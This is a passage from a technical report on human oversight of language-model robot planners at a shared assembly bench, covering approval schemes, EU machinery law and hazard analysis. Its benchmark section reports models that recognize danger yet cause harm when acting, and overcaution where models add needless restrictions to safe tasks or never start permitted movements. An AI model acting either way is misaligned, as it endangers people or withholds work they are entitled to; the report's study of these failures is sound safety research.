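| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or when it sees fit |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

A system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The gearbox station could detect parts automatically but still need a person's approval to turn the driver. KnowNo's level changes from one request to the next, because it acts on its own when only one option remains and offers a person the remaining options when there are several.

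The next table is a synthesis for the gearbox station and does not come from a standard. The level depends on how bad the worst outcome is, whether anyone can undo it, how much time there is to decide, and how uncertain the software is.

| Decision | Worst outcome | Can it be undone? | Time | Uncertainty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which screw to fetch | Lost time | Yes, before fitting | Seconds | Low | Robot (level 7) |
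| Which screw to fetch | Lost time | Yes, before fitting | Seconds | High | Worker, from a short list (level 3) |
| Tighten beside a hand | Injured finger | No | Seconds | Any | Worker approves each time (level 5) |
| Stop when a person is too close | Serious injury | No | Under a second | Any | Safety controller (level 7) |
| Restart after a protective stop | Serious injury | No | Minutes | Any | Person who can see the whole cell (level 1) |
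| Raise a speed or force limit | Serious injury | No | Days | Any | Engineer, after a new assessment (level 4 at most) |
| Start a new kind of task | Unknown | Unknown | Hours or days | Not yet measured | Engineer authorizes it, worker approves the plan (level 5) |

The robot's uncertainty affects whether a person must approve only for the screw, where the possible loss is small and a person can still correct the mistake. The irreversible decisions require approval even when the robot is highly confident. The stop is the exception, because waiting for approval would cause the injury that approval is meant to prevent.

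The table does not use level 6, in which silence counts as consent, because a worker who has not seen the message, or is wearing ear protection, would appear to agree. Level 6 may suit a harmless job such as tidying the rack, but not one that brings the arm near somebody. The law can also require human oversight in some of these cases.

### The roles people have now

Factories have not handed these decisions over to language models. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* (Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim, 2026) reports that, in surveys of smart factories, people still supervise, support decisions and deal with exceptions. The review defines "human-in-the-loop" as people being continuously involved in perception, decisions and control. This demanding definition would probably exclude a worker who only presses a button once per job.

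Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues find in their review that most work on language models in manufacturing does not deal adequately with human oversight, uncertainty or checking outputs in real time. They propose a structure that adds modules for these, including authorization, but present it as a way to organize research rather than as a tested design.

### KECRA: approving the plan before the robot moves

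*Knowledge-Enhanced Cobot Reasoning Assistant for Robot Manipulation* (Tang, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) describes KECRA, a robot assistant for the construction industry that has an operator check its plans at two points. GPT-4o first turns an instruction into a list of subtasks. The operator approves the list or explains what is wrong with it, in which case the model tries again. The model then turns the approved list into positions for the arms, which the operator also checks. The system stores the corrections in a knowledge graph and retrieves them for similar jobs.

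The researchers tested it on two simulated arms and four colored cubes, with 100 trials for each type of task:

| | One arm | Handover between arms | Long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and stored corrections | 95% | 89% | 77% |
| Approval only | 86% | 78% | 55% |
| Single prompt, no approval | 71% | 28% | 5% |

Approval and replanning clearly helped, especially with the harder tasks. The stored corrections also reduced the operator's work. Judging by the reported step counts, long instructions needed an average of about 1.4 rounds of correction with stored corrections and 3.1 without them.

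The first checkpoint would let the gearbox worker catch a wrong plate before the arm moves, like the on-screen check suggested for OntoPlan. KECRA's second checkpoint is less useful for safety. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the operator verifies the positions after the system sends them to the arms. This can catch a dropped cube but may be too late to prevent a collision, so a cobot cell should show the operator the path before the arm moves. The experiment also does not show how often a busy operator would approve a bad plan.

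### Does approval work?

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A robot that is nearly always right makes the problem worse, because the worker learns that checking is a waste of time. Using a second language model to check the plan is not a simple solution, since Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that such models also tend to accept plausible but wrong actions.

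For *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*, Kernan Freire, He and colleagues (2024) tried out voice assistants and chatbots in factories over two years and analyzed the views of 40 operators and managers. One operator reported that the cards for routine maintenance are "frequently turned around without the task being completed". Operators who see an approval button forty times a shift could easily start pressing it without checking what they are approving.

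Operators mostly welcomed the assistants as long as people remained in charge. One worried that inadequate answers would put safety at risk. The operators wanted to spend as little time as possible on each exchange, whereas managers wanted detailed records. These assistants shared knowledge and did not control robots, but operators would probably also resist an approval screen designed for complete records.

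Talking to a robot does not necessarily add to a person's workload. *Neuroergonomic Signatures of Improved Human–Robot Collaboration in LLM-Supported Industrial Workflows* (Trapero, Robin and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed robot program with one that people could change in ordinary language. In a simulated assembly task, the people who could change the program showed less strain and made fewer errors. The benefit came from being able to change the robot's path, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of asking people to approve a path.

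Approval given in good faith can also fail to prevent an accident. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in an accident register, describes a death in March 2018. A worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell and told the operator to restart the equipment. The worker watched two complete cycles, then entered one robot's area during the third, and the robot struck and killed the worker. Two people had agreed to the restart, but protecting someone who enters the area in a later cycle requires a safeguard that works in every cycle.

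A plant should therefore ask for approval rarely and make each request specific. Workers can check "Plate B, long screws, your left hand must be clear" more easily than "Approve plan?", which gives them no details. The approval should lapse when the plan changes or someone enters the cell. The plant can also measure whether people are checking by occasionally showing them a wrong plan while the arm is disabled and counting how many approve it.

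### When a person withdraws permission

A person who can give permission must also be able to take it back. However, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping partway through a physical action can create new risks. Suppose a supervisor cancels the order for variant B while the arm is holding a cover plate above the bench. If the arm freezes, the plate hangs over the place where the worker will reach next, and if the software cuts the power to a magnetic gripper, the plate falls.

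Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. After the order is canceled, moving the plate is no longer authorized, although it may be perfectly safe. If the scanner detects a person too close to the arm, the safety controller must stop the arm whatever it is carrying, and the gripper must keep its hold. When only the permission has gone, there is usually time for a better ending. Engineers should approve these endings, which Gill-Lakhowal calls exit states, in advance:

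| What the arm is doing | Problem with freezing there | Possible exit |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a plate | The load hangs over the bench | Set it down in an empty tray, then stop |
| Driving a screw halfway in | The plate may be loose or crooked | Back the screw out, then stop |
| Pressing a plate onto a finger | The finger stays trapped | Release the pressure and move away slowly |
| Moving with an empty gripper | Usually none | Stop at once |

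When someone withdraws permission, the station would select an exit from the approved list, and the arm would carry it out within the usual speed, distance and force limits. The language model should not invent an exit at that point. A trapped finger is a hazard whether or not anyone has withdrawn permission, so the exit for that case also has to work after a protective stop.

Existing control standards and safety functions may already define some exits, but Gill-Lakhowal advises plants to check which situations they cover. The recommended test withdraws permission at random points in the job and compares what the robot does with the approved exit. Plants should also record who approved the exit and how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. At the gearbox station, the test should include a loaded gripper and a half-driven screw, because an empty arm can stop almost anywhere without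 harm.

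## European law on AI in machinery after the 2026 amendments

Plants in the European Union will soon have legal duties on several of these points, including restarts, dropped loads and records of what safety software decided. Most of these duties come from the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from January 20, 2027. Further duties for AI that protects people from machines were due to come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, changed the law so that these further duties will come through the Machinery Regulation instead. The European Commission has until August 2028 to put them in place.

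### How the two laws divided the subject

The Machinery Regulation covers the design and construction of machines. Before a machine goes on sale or into use, its manufacturer must assess the risks, meet the essential health and safety requirements and attach the CE marking. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a plant that assembles its own gearbox station has the same duties.

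Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. For a short list of products, they must involve a notified body, an independent organization officially authorized to make such assessments. It examines the design, each individual machine or the manufacturer's quality system. Two of the six categories on the list concern AI. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other is machinery with a built-in system that has such behaviour and performs a safety function, in which case the notified body assesses only that system.

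Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the original regulation does not use the terms "robot" or "AI" and refers instead to combinations of autonomy and self-learning. Mahler considers the regulation an essential foundation for governing robots, but limited because it covers only safety.

The AI Act covers every sector and protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French organization that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. The AI Act and the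 Machinery Regulation could both have applied to that system at once.

### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Act lists the EU's product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as toys and medical devices. For products covered by Section B, the requirements have to be introduced through the law on that product.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. For high-risk AI in machinery, the AI Act now supplies little more than the classification rule in Article 6(1), an article on testing in real-world conditions and some closing provisions. The Commission must write the rest into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts under powers from the European Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block a delegated act within two months, or four if the period is extended.

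The Omnibus requires the delegated acts to reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission decides how to adapt these provisions to machines.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2, 2025 | Its general provisions and first prohibitions apply |
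| July 27, 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| August 2, 2026 | General starting date of the AI Act, without the high-risk requirements |
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk requirements apply to the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk requirements apply to AI in Section A products, and the delegated acts for machinery must apply by this date |

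A machine that a manufacturer places on the market before January 20, 2027, in conformity with the old directive, can stay on sale after that date.

### Rules for self-evolving and autonomous machines

The Machinery Regulation has special rules for machines that can work at different levels of autonomy and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The right-hand column shows how they apply to the gearbox station.

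| Subject | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on action | The control system must not take the machine outside its defined task and movement space | The arm may not fetch a plate from the next bench because its own rack is empty |
| Records | Safety software must allow data on its decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year | An investigator can see why the arm kept moving |
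| Correction | People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe | An engineer can withdraw a faulty rule at once |
| Risk assessment | The manufacturer must include foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution | The assessment covers corrections that the software will store and reuse |
| Communication | Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it will do and why, in a form they understand | The screen shows that the driver is about to turn, and for which screw |

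Taken literally, the wording covers only machines that both evolve and have some autonomy, so a planner that acts on its own but never evolves might fall outside these rules.

For every machine, the manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. A commercial version of GPTAlly that relied on its danger score to protect people would break this rule when it set the factor to 0 for a confident worker. A machine must also not drop what it is holding, which rules out cutting the power to a magnetic gripper while it holds a plate. Logs of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must cover five years after each upload.

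Restarting a machine after a stop normally requires a deliberate action on a control device, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. The decision table for the gearbox station is stricter. After a protective stop, only a person who can see the whole cell may order a restart.

### Does a fixed model evolve?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification, argues that the term includes models that stop learning before installation. It reasons that the behavior of a trained neural network is hard to predict whether or not training continues. On this reading, a fixed network that detects people would need assessment by a notified body.

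Part of the regulation supports Intertek's reading. One ground for putting a dangerous product on the notified-body list is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology, and fixed networks present that problem too. But the requirement to assess a machine's "intended evolution" concerns changes after it goes on the market, and a separate rule refers to a machine's "learning phase". This wording fits a machine that changes in use better than one that finished learning at the factory. The narrower reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but a manufacturer would take a considerable risk by relying on it without consulting a notified body or the authorities.

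A fixed language model with an editable ontology is an even harder case, because editing the ontology can change the station's behavior while the model stays the same. Much depends on who edits the ontology.

When a sensor records that arm_1 has picked up driver_1, the station only updates its facts, as any control system does. When an engineer adds variant C, a person has changed the machine, so "self-evolving" describes it poorly. The term fits much better when the software stores a worker's correction and applies it to later jobs, as KECRA does, because the station is then changing its own behavior. The legal text does not expressly settle any of these cases.

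The special rules cover self-evolving "behaviour or logic", whereas the list for notified bodies mentions only "behaviour" and adds "using machine learning approaches". An ontology that software extends by logical rules alone could therefore fall under the special rules without needing assessment by a notified body.

If an engineer's edit is a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation, the company that makes it becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine, with all the duties this brings. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain further protection necessary, such as a new protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. Adding a plate that differs only in its bolt pattern would probably not qualify, but adding one so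 sharp that the cell needs another scanner might. An integrator can reduce the uncertainty by listing in advance which plates, tools and rules the plant may change.

The plant operator also needs to know which software version is running. The regulation requires machines to identify the software they need for safe operation and to collect evidence of changes to software or configuration. If the ontology affects safety, that record should include its version along with the model's.

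### How far Article 14 still reaches

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must, as appropriate, be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

The article concerns people's ability to intervene, and the measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It does not require a worker to approve each screw, so a plant that wants approval before the screwdriver turns next to a worker's hand has to decide that in its own risk assessment.

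The Machinery Regulation already has counterparts to some of this. Stop controls take priority over start controls, people must be able to correct a self-evolving machine, and such a machine must explain its planned actions where relevant. The regulation has no explicit rule on automation bias, but designers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This is a useful test of oversight under Article 14. A station where someone has to watch a screen all shift in case the planner makes a mistake would provide little oversight in practice.

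The Omnibus did not amend Article 14, but the article's requirements will apply to AI that is high-risk as a safety component of a machine only through the delegated acts. Those acts need not reflect Article 26, which requires companies using high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent people. The Machinery Regulation mainly binds companies that make or sell machines, so workplace safety law may be left to determine who supervises a robot arm in use.

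Article 14 can still apply directly to other software at the same bench. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers or allocate tasks according to their personal traits or behavior. A function that gave the harder screws at the gearbox station to whoever had made the fewest mistakes that month could be high-risk under this list, even if it had no effect on safety. The move to Section B does not exempt such a function, and the full requirements would apply from December 2, 2027.

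### Three versions of the gearbox station

Classification depends mainly on the definition of "safety component", which differs between the two laws. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component is "designed or intended to fulfil a safety function" and its failure endangers people. It must also be placed on the market separately, which is why systems built into a machine have their own category.

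Under the AI Act's new definition, introduced by the Omnibus, a component is a safety component if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety" or if it is one "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety of persons", whatever its purpose. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or quality control, unless a failure would endanger somebody.

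On these definitions, three versions of the station would probably come out as follows. Each uses a language model with fixed weights.

| | Model only explains | Model plans, separate safety functions protect | Model sets the safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it meant to protect people? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it need a notified body? | No | No | Yes, if a fixed model can be self-evolving |
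| Is it high-risk under Article 6(1)? | No | Probably not | Yes, on the same condition |

*The explaining station.* The model rewords what the ontology records about a finished run, so the exclusion for user assistance should apply. It might not if workers relied on the text to decide when to put a hand under the driver, because false reassurance could then lead to an injury. The model would stay out of that role if ordinary software gave fixed warnings and a scanner stopped the arm regardless of any text. The AI Act still imposes some lighter duties, such as supporting staff's understanding of AI and, for providers of generative systems, marking machine-generated text.

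In the planning station, the model chooses plates and the order of steps, while a scanner and a safety controller limit distance, speed and force. The model's purpose is production. A bad plan could still endanger someone in a way those safety functions miss, for instance if the robot grips a plate where it will slip, so the planner might be a safety component under the second alternative in the AI Act. It would probably still not be high-risk, because Article 6(1) also requires that the product be subject to third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment only for systems "ensuring safety functions", and the planner ensures none. The manufacturer still has to address the slipping plate in the ordinary risk assessment.

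If the model at the limit-setting station chooses the stopping distance, it performs part of a safety function. Under Intertek's reading, the cell needs a notified body and the model is high-risk. Under the narrower reading, a fixed model inside the cell needs no notified body, so it does not meet the second condition in Article 6(1) and is not high-risk. It would then be exempt from both the outside assessment and the future requirements because one term is undefined. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted this for software that decides how close an arm may come to a person.

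The result could change if a supplier sold the limit-setting software separately. The Machinery Regulation has another list of products, which includes "logic units to ensure safety functions" and devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if harmonised standards, which give a presumption of compliance, cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation are not yet available, according to EUROGIP, so a supplier whose software counted as a logic unit would probably need a notified body.

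Even with a certificate, a model that relaxes a limit at a worker's request would be hard to justify, because the ban on hazardous changes to settings applies to all three stations. A model that only selects stricter settings, each tested beforehand, fits the rule much better. In a design like the Shanghai agent, the language model works before the machine runs and engineers verify its numbers, so the classification that matters would be that of the neural network that detects people.

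### Relief from double certification and the risk of a gap

EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments of a safety component under the AI Act and of the whole machine. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing about the provisional text for the law firm Taylor Wessing, likewise describe the change as an end to cumulative rules. The law firm Linklaters welcomes it in *Omnibus Agreement* (2026). A small integrator that builds a few cells a year could save a lot of money by needing only one set of documents and one assessment.

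The saving may be smaller than "double certification" suggests. According to the Omnibus, the AI Act already let companies include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. Manufacturers also don't yet know what the delegated acts will require. Linklaters observes that legislators postponed deciding how the AI Act and product-specific laws interact.

The opposing concern is that machines with AI in their safety functions will go on sale before the detailed rules exist. The Machinery Regulation starts to apply just over 18 months before the deadline for the delegated acts. During that time, a manufacturer has to keep records of safety decisions and make self-evolving machines correctable, but faces no equivalent of the AI Act's detailed requirements on training data, automation bias or reporting serious incidents. BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* accepts that the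 Omnibus resolves the double regulation, but describes the law as a whole as a retreat from the EU's "regulation-first" approach.

The AI Act's requirements for AI in products were originally due in August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them by a year for toys and medical devices too, so the move to the Machinery Regulation did not cause this wait by itself. But machinery faces a particular risk, which is that the Commission may finish the delegated acts late. On August 2, 2028, the requirements will apply to toys automatically, but to machines only if the delegated acts are in force. The deadline is binding, but the Omnibus contains no substitute rules if the Commission misses it.

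Until standards on high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act and be presumed to comply. However, slow progress on those standards was one reason for postponing the AI Act's requirements. Ahmadi and Haas advise that, until the standards are available, manufacturers should base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology, partly to limit their liability.

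## Assessing a whole cell: hazard analysis of battery disassembly and the limits of testing

A manufacturer has to assess the risks of the whole machine, whatever the delegated acts eventually contain, and the assessment can only cover hazards that somebody has thought of. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts find hazards by examining how each part can fail. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT, they examine how each command could be unsafe even when nothing is broken. A cell with a language-model planner needs both analyses, because a gripper can wear out and a planner can send a working gripper to the wrong place.

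### FMEA: how parts fail

In an FMEA, a team lists the ways each part could fail and what would happen then. The team usually gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores shows what to fix first. With invented scores, three lines for the gearbox station could look like this:

| Part and failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
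|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper pad wears smooth | Plate slips and falls | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| Torque sensor reads low | Driver overtightens the screw | 4 | 3 | 6 | 72 |
| Scanner output sticks at "clear" | Arm does not stop for the worker | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 |

The failure most likely to kill somebody comes last. Many teams therefore act on any failure with a top severity score, whatever its product.

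*AI-driven FMEA* (2025) describes manual FMEA as laborious, prone to human error and often insufficient for complex designs. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, language models did some of this work by reading automotive system diagrams and filling in the form. They matched expert-approved answers 92% of the time when extracting signals and sorting components, but only 70–90% when scoring the risks. Scoring errors are also harder to catch, because an engineer can check a signal against the diagram, but a severity of 6 that should be 9 looks like a difference of opinion.

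The planner is hard to assess with such a table. A team can enter "planner produces a wrong plan" on one line but has no failure data on which to base the occurrence score. A command that was right can also become dangerous two seconds later.

### STPA: commands that are unsafe although nothing is broken

STPA starts with the losses that people want to prevent and the states of the whole system that could lead to them. In *STPA LLM Smoke Detector*, a worked analysis of a household smoke alarm, the hazard is a fire in a home whose alarm cannot give an effective warning, not a dead battery in itself. Repeated unnecessary warnings are also a hazard, because they can lead people to disable an alarm that has no fault.

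The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and which information comes back. At the gearbox station, the worker instructs the planner, the planner commands the arm and puts instructions on the worker's screen, and sensors report what happened. For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe, and they write a constraint that would prevent each one:

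| How a command can be unsafe | At the gearbox station | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The screen asks the worker to seat the plate, but the planner has not sent the arm away | The screen may ask for a hand at the housing only after a position sensor reports that the arm has parked |
| Given when it should not be | The planner orders the arm to tighten screw_3 while the worker's fingers hold the plate | The driver turns only while the worker holds down two buttons, one with each hand |
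| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner orders a lift before the gripper has closed fully | The arm's controller blocks lifting until the grip reaches a set force |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The planner keeps the driver turning after the screw is tight, and the bit jumps out toward the worker | The driver stops itself at the torque limit, and after a fixed time in any case |

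Finally, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe command. The planner might order tightening next to a hand because the *isClear* fact was two seconds old, or because it misinterpreted "it's on" as meaning that the plate was ready. It might treat the worker's approval for screw_2 as approval for screw_3, or it might send the command at a safe moment but the network might deliver it late. A better language model would mainly help with the misinterpretation of "it's on", while the two buttons protect the worker's hands in all four cases.

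STPA gives no probabilities, and it depends on the people who draw the diagram. If they forget the cleaner who wipes the bench at six o'clock, the analysis will leave the cleaner out too. It also takes a lot of work, since ten commands already give 40 entries before anybody considers different situations. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes completing an analysis, managing it and tracing its results as challenging and time-consuming for engineers.

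### Taking apart a car battery

Disassembling a used electric-car battery is a harder case than fastening a cover. The cells stay charged after a worker disconnects the pack, so nobody can switch a battery module off. An FMEA would include a cracked insulating sleeve on the robot's tool. STPA would add a command to unscrew a busbar, the metal strip that connects cells, before the worker has covered the adjacent terminals. That command could cause a short circuit even if the tool and arm worked as designed.

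Alenjareghi, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly*, combined the two methods in software that identifies unsafe commands, traces failures and recommends precautions. They built it in four configurations:

- *TF-IDF*, an older technique that ranks texts by the words they share with a question and gives rare words more weight
- *Fine-tuned models*, which are language models with additional training
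- *Retrieval-augmented generation*
- *Retrieval with a knowledge graph* built from safety standards

They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two small open models, Qwen2.5 and Ministral. GPT-4.1 with retrieval and the knowledge graph did best. It found 92% of the known hazards (hazard recall), had a compliance precision of 97%, and committed no safety violations. In a case study on battery modules, the system covered mechanical, electrical and chemical hazards as well as strain on the worker's body.

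This is a good result for models that are now old, and current models would probably miss fewer hazards. It also supports using a graph of standards, which can connect a limit to the situation in which it applies. But the 8% of hazards that were missed matter more than the 92% that were identified. An overlooked awkward posture and an overlooked live terminal lower recall by the same amount. Recall also depends on who wrote the reference list, because a hazard missing from both the list and the model's output does not affect the score.

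The study's language scores are weaker evidence because, like the similarity score for the robot's explanations, they can stay high when the meaning is reversed. The best system scored 72.0 on ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account. The instruction "Measure the voltage after you remove the busbar" could kill the person who follows it, yet it would score 87.5 against the same sentence with "before" in place of "after".

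Alenjareghi and colleagues want the system to give advice in real time, which could help a worker who has never seen a particular battery. But no engineer will have reviewed the advice before the worker receives it, so the covers and insulated tools should already be in place, whatever the advice is.

### Using a model to check a model

Querying a model several times independently and merging the answers can reduce omissions. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) applies this method to STPA, and its theoretical analysis predicts that omissions fall exponentially with the number of runs. If each run missed a particular hazard 8% of the time, three independent runs would all miss it about once in 2,000 attempts (0.08³).

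Runs of one model are not fully independent. If the document does not mention that a swollen cell can burst when the gripper squeezes it, and the model does not supply this hazard itself, the hundredth run will probably omit it too. Using a different model helps somewhat, but models are trained on much of the same text, so a person who has taken batteries apart is a more independent source.

A plant could also have a second model judge the first one's answers. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 robot safety decisions. Two human experts agreed with each other 99% of the time. The best of five model judges, GPT-5, agreed with the experts' consensus on 93–94% of decisions and had a false-positive rate of 4.5–5.9%, so it passed roughly one in 20 of the answers that the experts rejected. The highest false-positive rate among the other judges was 13.7%. Replacing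 GPT-5 with another judge changed the overall scores of the models being compared by at most 1.5 percentage points. Such a judge is good enough for comparing models, but it should not be the final check on whether a hazard analysis is complete.

The order of the work also affects what people notice. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared three ways for experts to use ChatGPT in an STPA of automatic emergency braking: asking once for the whole analysis, feeding the model one step at a time, or reviewing each answer before asking the next question. In the hazard identification tool from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, the model first drafts a description of the system and its requirements, and it proposes hazards only after engineers have reviewed the draft.

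For a cobot cell, it seems better still for people to write their own list of hazards before they see the model's. If they start from the model's long, fluent list, they may correct its wording and never look for hazards it left out.

### Tests of whether models recognize danger

Testing the planner might seem to offer a shortcut. If a model reliably recognizes danger, the argument goes, it needs less protection around it. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark is a prominent test of this ability. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built the second version from US hospital injury reports and from limits on what a robot may do, for which they also consulted industrial robot standards. Models generated the scenarios, pictures and videos, and people supplied the correct answers. It has three parts:

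- 319 written scenarios, with questions about the likely injury and the effect of a proposed action
- 287 short videos, with questions about whether somebody will get hurt and the last moment at which a robot could prevent it
- 164 pictures with a constraint, such as a maximum load, where the model has to point to objects it may handle

In September 2025, the three leading models correctly named the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. The best score for judging what an action would do was only 74%. With the pictures, models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. On the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last moment for stepping in by an average of 0.75 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 meters.

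Newer models do far better. Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans robots' tasks, on July 30, 2026. In Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google reports large gains on following safety instructions and on detecting people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives the figures:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Human proximity, 1 m |
|---|---|---|
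| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

Google has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it tests whether a model refuses unsafe calls to the robot's software, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person when it is uncertain. These abilities are closer to what a planner at a shared bench needs.

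According to Parada, a key requirement of collaborative safety standards is that the robot stops safely when somebody comes too close. The standards also require the stop to be reliable. A proximity score of 93% means seven wrong answers in every hundred, and a safety scanner with that error rate would not be sold. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage.

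### Recognizing a danger and then causing it

A model can also recognize a danger when asked and ignore it when acting. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, gave twelve models control of a simulated robot arm in 91 household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm. "Close the microwave" is harmless, for example, unless a cat is in the way of the door. The researchers also asked each model whether the same instructions were risky, without letting it act. These are the results for five of the models:

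| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Of these five models, GPT-6 Luna recognized the most danger and also caused the most harm. Qwen caused little harm because it failed at nearly everything it tried. In about half of all harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Claude Fable 5.2 more often noticed a danger and tried to work around it. In one scene, it took care not to bump into a baby but put medicine next to the baby.

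Harm was most common, at 49.7% of episodes, when the instruction was an ordinary request and only the picture showed the danger. "Tighten screw_3" is such a request when someone's hand is on the plate. The models ran at a low reasoning setting and their instructions did not mention safety, so a carefully configured planner should do better. But plant operators can't infer from a model's high score on questions about danger that it will act safely.

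EmbodiSafety includes industrial as well as domestic scenes. The model has to identify the risk, choose the right kind of response (such as going ahead, asking a question, taking precautions or calling a person) and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of sixteen existing models, got everything right in 56.1% of single-image tasks and 61.5% of tasks that showed a sequence of events. It never agreed to a harmful request, but it put needless restrictions on 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks.

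Excessive caution also appeared on a real robot. *LEASH* (2026) reports that four leading models had no safe successes at moving a cleaver around a person's hand or passing somebody a small knife. In many trials, the robot did not begin the required movement. Not starting is better than injuring someone, but a plant would learn little from these trials about how the models handle a blade near a hand once they do start.

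### What a test without errors can show

Suppose a planner passes every test. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The Siemens experiment produced no invented names in 72 constrained queries. By itself, that count is compatible with a true error rate as high as 4.1%, or more than one gearbox in a batch of forty. The battery study's rate of zero safety violations should be read with the same caution, because even fifty cases without a violation would be compatible with a true rate as high as 5.8%.

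The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. The 72 queries were twelve questions repeated at six plants. If the result depended entirely on the question, the experiment would contain only twelve independent trials, and the error rate could be as high as 22%. Testing a thousand rewordings of "fetch the plate" likewise provides little evidence about what happens when the plate is missing.

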